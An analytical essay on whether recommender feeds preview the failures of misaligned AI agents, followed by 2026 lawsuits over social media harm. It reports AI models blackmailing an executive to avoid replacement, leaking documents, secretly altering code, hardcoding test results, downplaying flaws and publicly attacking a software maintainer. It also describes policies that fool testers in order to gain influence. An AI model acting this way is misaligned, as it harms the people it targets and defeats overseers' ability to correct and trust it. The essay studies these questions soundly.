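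Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. The careers organization 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AGI alignment would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%, so the two put the benefit of aligning recommenders at 1–10% of that, or a 0.01–0.1% reduction in risk. Vendrov had very little confidence in these numbers, and both could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%.

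They also saw how the work could backfire. If recommenders became helpful and trustworthy, people might get used to trusting AI and hand over more decisions to it. If the methods that worked on recommenders then failed on more capable systems, this false confidence would have made the world less safe. Companies could also misuse the methods, since a tool that reduces anger in a feed can also increase it.

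So far, some methods have moved the other way, from chatbots to recommenders, as at Kuaishou. This weakens Vendrov and Nixon's case for developing new methods on recommenders first, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

### Is there a harm to preview?

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah was unconvinced that recommenders cause serious problems. His position was "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not". He didn't trust the sources that Vendrov and Nixon cited, and pointed out that many of the supposed problems seem to predate recommenders. When a commenter argued that social media companies have an obvious incentive to build systems that keep people on their platforms, Shah replied that such reasoning is enough to raise a hypothesis but not to conclude that it's likely.

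Vendrov and Nixon largely accepted this. In October 2021 they added a note saying that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. That is fair, because researchers can practice on a system that does little damage. But recommenders can preview the harm from misaligned agents only if they harm people themselves.

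The evidence has improved since 2021. After Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, we can be fairly confident that optimizing engagement shows people some content they'd rather not see. It is much less certain that it causes the serious social damage that makes the analogy with misaligned agents alarming, because large randomized experiments have found little or no effect on hostility or well-being.

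### Do agents go wrong for the same reason?

Companies do train language models on proxies, which is how some chatbots learned to flatter their users. Models that work as agents also optimize for their scores. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely do things such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems with their work.

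Shah also objected to the idea that recommenders and agents fail for the same reason. He thought the core of the alignment problem was a system that acts deliberately and plans in situations it hasn't seen before. Recommenders don't do this, so he expected little of the work on them to carry over and advised working on AI alignment directly.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are a possible counterexample. They can learn sequences of choices, and they constantly encounter new users and new posts. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans built used its polarizing strategy on users who weren't part of its training. But those users behaved much like the ones it had trained on, so it could repeat what had worked before. It couldn't have come up with a different strategy in response to, for example, news that its owners were about to change how they measured clicks.

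Shah is therefore right about the recommenders we know of. But some of the failures people worry about in more advanced AI don't require planning. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use in conversations only one exchange long. Whether feeds are a useful preview depends on which failure we want to predict.

### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described two ways AI could go badly wrong.

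In the first, people get what they measure. Trial and error works well for goals that we can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping them decide whether they should. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. Companies would raise their profits and police forces would reduce reported crime, but increasingly by manipulating people and hiding failures. People would gradually lose their influence over where society is going, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

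In the second scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that understands the world and seeks influence would also score well, because a high score is a good way to get people to rely on it. It would behave well until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of their automated systems.

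Christiano warns that careless testing could make this second problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of candidate policies seek influence. Each round of testing for good behavior rejects 30% of the remaining honest policies, which make clumsy mistakes, but only 10% of the influence-seekers, which try harder to impress the tester. Influence-seekers make up 6.3% of the survivors after one round and 39% after ten.

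Recommender feeds fit the first story well. Facebook wanted to encourage meaningful interactions, but it measured them by comments and reshares, and its feed ended up promoting outrage. The second story requires a policy that understands the world well enough to recognize why pleasing a tester is useful, and a click predictor has no such understanding.

Feeds also match only the early part of the first story. Christiano expects that people will at first cope by noticing problems, improving their proxies and adding restrictions, as YouTube and Facebook have done. Later, he expects, the systems will become too complex for people to correct, and the combined effect of millions of optimizers will work against any large attempt to fix them. Nothing like this has happened with a feed. When YouTube stopped ranking by clicks, the old ranking system didn't prevent the change. Resistance has come from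 companies instead, as with Facebook's "good for the world" model.

The difference matters because a harm that people can reverse is much less serious than one they can't. It's also the main problem with the premise that more capable systems will fail like feeds, only more severely. The failure would be permanent only if something kept people from correcting it. A system that seeks influence could prevent correction, but that would be a different kind of failure from a feed's.

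Christiano doesn't draw a sharp line between the two failures, and says it may be hard to tell a system whose proxy has broken down from one that was never pursuing the proxy. The models that Redwood Research calls "fitness-seeking" seem to fall in between. Their motives center on doing well in training and tests, so they optimize a measure as a feed does, but they might also realize, as a feed would not, that they could score better by gaining control over whoever does the measuring. Redwood Research thinks such motives could lead to people losing power to AI, but calls its analysis speculative.

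### Is optimization itself the danger?

If strong optimization is dangerous with or without an agent, it matters less that feeds aren't agents. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that it is dangerous either way, using a story about a language model that is very good at producing useful text but has no desires, memory or long-term plans.

In the story, a user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a few lines of code that would prompt it for ideas, prompt it again for programs to carry out each idea, and run them all. The user doesn't run the code. If they had, the programs might have coordinated and improved one another until they became a powerful agent devoted to paperclips. The model had no goal of producing this outcome. It suggested the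 code because its training had made it good at finding effective answers, and an agent is an effective way to get things done.

A commenter on the essay tries to explain why a highly optimized result tends to be dangerous. Human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and pushing one thing to an extreme usually pushes others out of their normal range. This is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which everything the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum.

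A feed's narrow domain also limits how far the argument applies to it. In the discussion of the essay, a commenter gives the example of measuring a piece of wood extremely precisely, and the author agrees that the result would be harmless, mainly because the domain is so narrow. A feed can only choose and order posts. Its domain is wider than it looks, because people write new posts to suit the ranking, but it's still far narrower than that of a model that can write and run code.

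The best objection is that optimization and agency can't be separated neatly. One commenter argues that a system has to think while carrying out a plan, not only while making one. The author replies that the model in the story also works one step at a time, and that coming up with a good next action is different from taking it.

That distinction is real, but the story supports the objection. The first version of the code might crash at the first error. It becomes a threat only after its programs learn to handle errors, keep track of one another's work and shut down rivals, and by then they are an agent. *Agents are dangerous* gives a more general reason to expect this. An agent with a general ability to search for solutions can optimize anything its model of the world covers, so its domain isn't narrowly limited the way a feed's is.

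Strong optimization can therefore do harm without an agent, as the feed that only sorts also showed. But the catastrophe in the essay happens because the optimizer can create an agent, which a feed that ranks posts can't do.

### What agents did when faced with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a failure unlike a feed's. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by having them manage email for fictional companies. In the main test, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop the replacement.

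Anthropic then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In the first test, the model faced replacement by a better-performing model with the same goals. In the second, it did not face replacement, but it could leak secret documents to a company that shared its goal. The table shows how often five of the models took the harmful action, out of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
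|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone and only one leaked a document, in a single run, so the models were responding to their situation. In other runs, several wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then chose it anyway, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

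Feeds do not reason this way about threats to their goals or their continued operation. A ranking model cannot detect that its owners plan to replace it, and it has no means of stopping them. Product testing favors versions of a feed that score well, but if managers decide to retire one anyway, it keeps ranking posts as before until they switch it off.

The blackmail also seems to have had a different cause from the harm done by feeds. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) considers two explanations. One is that the behavior came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and that later training didn't do enough to discourage it. The other is that later training accidentally rewarded the behavior, which would have been a proxy failure. Anthropic now believes the first is largely right. At the time, nearly all of its alignment training consisted of ordinary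 chats in which the model had no tools.

The remedy was different too. Training a model on examples of good behavior in similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to 3%. A click predictor can't learn from such explanations, so a platform has to change what it rewards or restrict what the recommender may show.

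Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but newer models may recognize the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so.

Lynch and colleagues also found new kinds of misbehavior in simulations with more recent models from several companies. For example, a model secretly changed code in an experiment it objected to. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results don't measure how common such behavior is in practice. They also mention a case from outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind.

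### What carries over from feeds to agents

Feeds are a good guide to what happens when a company trains a system on a convenient measure of approval. Short tests can favor the wrong changes, as platforms learned from clickbait years before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o. A company may also knowingly keep a harmful measure because the alternative would reduce visits. An AI company that depends on keeping its users could face the same choice.

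But a platform that tries a new ranking on 1% of its users can expect the software to work the same way for everyone else, because a ranking model has no concept of being tested. An AI company can't assume this about an agent, which may act differently if it concludes that it is in a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

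Experience with correcting feeds doesn't carry over to agents either. X can change the weight on a reply, and the ranking uses the new weight the same day. An agent that understands that a correction would change its goals could try to prevent it, and we can't learn how likely that is from the history of feeds. Vendrov and Nixon's warning about false confidence applies here. If every platform fixed its feed, we would know that people can choose better measures and that companies can be persuaded to use them, but we still wouldn't know whether a capable agent would let anyone change its goals.

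## Do recommenders refute the idea of harms specific to agents?

The opposite argument is that feeds do slow, widespread harm without being agents, so we shouldn't single out agents as the source of such harm. Whether this follows depends on what people who worry about agency are claiming.

### What Chan and colleagues claim

Chan and colleagues expect increasingly agentic systems to cause *systemic, delayed* harm, meaning harm that pervades a society and isn't immediate. They think such harm may be more insidious than the immediate kind, because even a system that makes only low-stakes decisions can, over many of them, do lasting damage that is hard to repair. One of their examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

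They also expect other kinds of harm. People might hand over so many important decisions that they can no longer govern themselves collectively, or power might concentrate further among those who build and run the systems. An agentic system might also pursue money or influence because these help achieve almost any other goal.

Chan and colleagues don't claim that only agents can do systemic, delayed harm, although they promise in their introduction to demonstrate the "unique and important harms" that can result from agency. They grant that automated decision-making in places such as hospitals and courts often does similar harm, and that many of the harms people blame on social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long horizons. They treat long-horizon recommenders as an additional reason for concern, because these have an incentive to change their users.

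### One counterexample, two possible targets

Agents are not the only source of diffuse, delayed harm that is hard to attribute. Leaded gasoline, which is not an agent, harmed children around the world for decades. The claim that only agents cause this kind of harm is therefore false, whether or not recommenders cause it too. If we limit the claim to software, a click-predicting feed seems like a good counterexample, provided that it does cause this kind of harm.

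That is less certain than it sounds. The best-established harm is showing people content they'd rather not see. This harm is diffuse but immediate, and Milli and colleagues could trace it to Twitter's ranking in a single study. The harms that would take years to develop are still in dispute. Chan and colleagues never made the bold claim, so refuting it doesn't refute them.

A more plausible claim is that more agency tends to bring more of this harm. One harmful feed can't refute a tendency, just as one nonsmoker with lung cancer can't refute the link between smoking and cancer. To test the claim, we'd have to compare systems that differ in agency but optimize the same proxy. The invented harm scores below illustrate why the proxy matters.

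| System | Harm with a poor proxy | Harm with a better proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Click predictor | 6 | 1 |
| Long-horizon learner | 9 | 4 |

For either proxy, the long-horizon learner does 3 points more harm than the click predictor. But if we compared a click predictor that has the poor proxy (6 points) with a long-horizon learner that has the better one (4 points), agency would seem to reduce harm.

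Simulations that held the engagement signal constant and lengthened only the horizon give the graded claim some support, although a longer horizon can also teach a learner to avoid whatever drives users away. The simulations measured changes in simulated users' tastes, not systemic harm. YouTube's live test of a long-horizon ranking doesn't settle the question either, because longer sessions could be good or bad for the people watching.

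Even this comparison changes more than the horizon. A learner that maximizes clicks over the next month has a different target from one that maximizes the next click, and the monthly total may be a better or worse proxy for what users want. Horizon is also only one of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency. They call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can study when agency causes harm or is correlated with it. Without such measurements, the graded claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

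Some evidence suggests that agency can push harm toward the opposite pattern. When AI models blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests, the harm had one victim, happened the same afternoon and left a written record. Another agent attacked a matplotlib volunteer in a published article. But we should expect to hear about cases like these first, because a test that lasts an afternoon can't detect harm that takes years to develop.

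Chan and colleagues also say that an agent's harm might be harder to explain, because analyzing one decision probably isn't enough to understand why the agent made a long series of them. The reason may lie in an overall plan, which a click predictor doesn't have.

### Using recommenders both ways

Using feeds as a preview of misaligned agents is in tension with using them as proof that harm doesn't require an agent. The more agentic a recommender is, the more it resembles the agents it is supposed to preview, but the less it shows about harm without agents.

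Using different recommenders for the two arguments doesn't avoid the problem. A click predictor is a good counterexample because it plans very little, and a long-horizon recommender is a better preview because it is more like an agent. But most of what we know about harm to real users comes from feeds that rank by immediate engagement, while the evidence that long-horizon recommenders manipulate people comes from simulations. Someone who cites the harm from those feeds to show how dangerous long-horizon recommenders are assumes that the difference in agency doesn't matter.

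It is better to separate the mechanism of a harm (how it comes about) from its *harm profile* (how diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute it is). Selection on a poor proxy is a mechanism that can operate in both a click predictor and an agent. Clickbait on YouTube and flattery from GPT-4o probably shared this mechanism, but users noticed the flattery within days, so one mechanism can produce harms with different profiles. Leaded gasoline shows that harms with different mechanisms can also have the same profile.

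The claim that click-predicting feeds preview one way agents can fail is consistent with the claim that diffuse, delayed harm doesn't require an agent, because the first is about the mechanism of harm and the second is about its profile. But this distinction supports only a modest version of the first claim, one that leaves out failures that depend on planning.

### Is it just the number of users?

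A feed's harm may be diffuse simply because so many people use it. Chan and colleagues cite the scale of social media, with almost three billion people on Facebook, as a reason for caution while the evidence of harm is mixed. If a feed wastes one minute of each user's day, three billion users lose 50 million hours a day. A copy of that feed with 3,000 users would waste only 50 hours a day, though the software is equally agentic and each user loses the same amount.

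Scale can also explain why harm is hard to attribute. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10% of teenagers would become depressed without an app and 10.5% with it. Among ten million teenage users, the app would cause 50,000 of the 1,050,000 cases, or one in 21, and nobody could tell from the totals which ones. This difficulty would arise even if the app did no learning or planning.

However, scale may itself be a result of agency. No company could hire enough editors to choose posts for each of three billion people, so a personalized feed can only become that large if it acts without human approval, which Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. They also expect systems with more agency to do many tasks more cheaply, which would encourage companies to use them widely. If agency leads to scale, and scale makes harm diffuse, then a study that compared only systems with equal numbers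 of users would miss part of agency's effect.

The number of people a system affects is a poor explanation for why some harms take a long time to appear. A chatbot could erode one doctor's skills over a year even if nobody else used it. The delay depends more on what is being damaged, since skills and habits change slowly.

### Can a court attribute the harm?

A harm can be "hard to attribute" because it's unclear what caused it or who should be held responsible for it. American courts had to deal with both questions in 2026.

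The first test case in Los Angeles went to trial against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, after Snap and TikTok settled. According to SFist (2026), lawyers for the plaintiff, Kaley G.M., said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She was 20 when the jury ruled on March 25. It found both companies negligent in designing platforms that harm young people and set damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). Half of the $6 million was punitive, because the jury also found that they had acted with malice. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reported that the trial lasted almost seven weeks and that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence.

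The jury had to attribute harm to particular companies, and it assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

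The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that the penalty was for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook and for exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. State investigators had posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's responses, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Such evidence is easier to trace than a slow decline in someone's mental health.

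A New Mexico judge went further on August 6, ruling that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and were a public nuisance. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

Later that month, Meta agreed to settle with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, eight days after a federal trial began in Oakland. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) put the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. About $5 billion of that depends on other major platforms agreeing to similar changes, according to MLex (2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

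Settlements have also ended other cases before a jury could decide what caused the harm. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled the first federal case by a school district in May, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies. *TikTok settles second addiction case* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June TikTok followed YouTube in settling with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts remained open after Meta's settlement with the states, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

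In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion, the largest award, for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that the jury in that case had found 26 willful lies. Because the award was for deception, it isn't evidence that engagement ranking harms people.

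### What did the courts blame?

The courts mostly blamed the companies' decisions and the design of the apps as a whole, of which ranking was only one part. The New Mexico judge found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people on its platforms longer. Endless scrolling and autoplay don't need machine learning, since an app could let users scroll endlessly through posts in chronological order. Notifications can also work without it, although Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide when to send them.

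The remedies in the proposed settlement with the states follow the same pattern. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications at night or during school. Meta would have to hide like counts from them and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Only one of the main terms deals directly with personalized ranking, by giving teenagers the option of a feed without it.

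These cases are therefore better evidence that harm doesn't require an agent than that recommenders cause harm. If autoplay did much of the damage, then a feature with almost no agency was enough to cause harm, but we can learn little from these cases about click predictors and even less about long-horizon learners.

Plaintiffs may focus on design for a legal reason. Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a critical commentary from the technology blog Techdirt, argues that lawyers got around this law by relabeling editorial decisions about other people's content as "product design defects". Whether or not this description is fair, lawyers have good reason to treat ranking as one feature of a defective product, so we can't infer from their complaints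 how much of the harm they think ranking caused.

The next Los Angeles trial shows how many things can be blamed for a harm. Jury selection began on October 28 in a case that two young women brought against Meta and Snap, according to ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). They blame features such as view counts, push notifications and "Snapstreaks", which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. The companies dispute different steps in the attribution. Snap points to its design, saying that its app opens to a camera and not to a feed or a ranking of other people's posts. Meta points to other causes, saying that one plaintiff used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook and that her personal circumstances were a substantial factor.

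### Slow, disputed attribution

Kaley's verdict came about 14 years after she first used YouTube. The states' investigation followed newspaper reports that began in 2021 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), and the settlement came about five years after those first reports. New Mexico's case was quicker, reaching its first verdict a little over two years after the lawsuit was filed in December 2023. Some of this time went on ordinary legal procedure, which would be slow even if the cause of the harm were obvious.

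Scientists and courts also ask different questions. Techdirt argues that the verdicts rest on a scientific premise that experts have repeatedly called wrong. The randomized experiments by Stray and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues give this criticism some support, because neither found that changing a feed's ranking affected well-being. But they estimated average effects, while the Los Angeles jury had to decide what had happened to one person.

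An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a ranking lowers the well-being of 1% of users by one standard deviation, a large effect, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. To detect this reliably, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group, far more than Stray's or Gauthier's had. The experiments also tested only ranking, so they can't rule out harm from notifications or endless scrolling.

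This doesn't mean that the jury was right about Kaley. If an app causes one in 21 cases of depression, as in the invented example above, a randomly chosen depressed user probably didn't become depressed because of it. Without other evidence, the app would have to more than double the risk to be the more likely explanation. Details of a person's life can change the odds, such as symptoms that began soon after they started using the app for hours a day. An app can also worsen an illness that it didn't start. A jury has to weigh such details without knowing what would have happened if the same person hadn't used the app.

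The verdicts therefore weaken the claim that nobody can be held responsible for diffuse, delayed harm, but they don't show that the causes of such harm are easy to find. The courts could hold Meta responsible without deciding how much ranking contributed or whether the software was an agent. Measuring ranking's contribution would require data that the companies control. The proposed settlement would give an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information, mainly to check that the company keeps its promises. If outside researchers had similar access, they could compare teenagers' well-being under different rankings. That might make the harm easier to attribute, even though the software would be as agentic as before.
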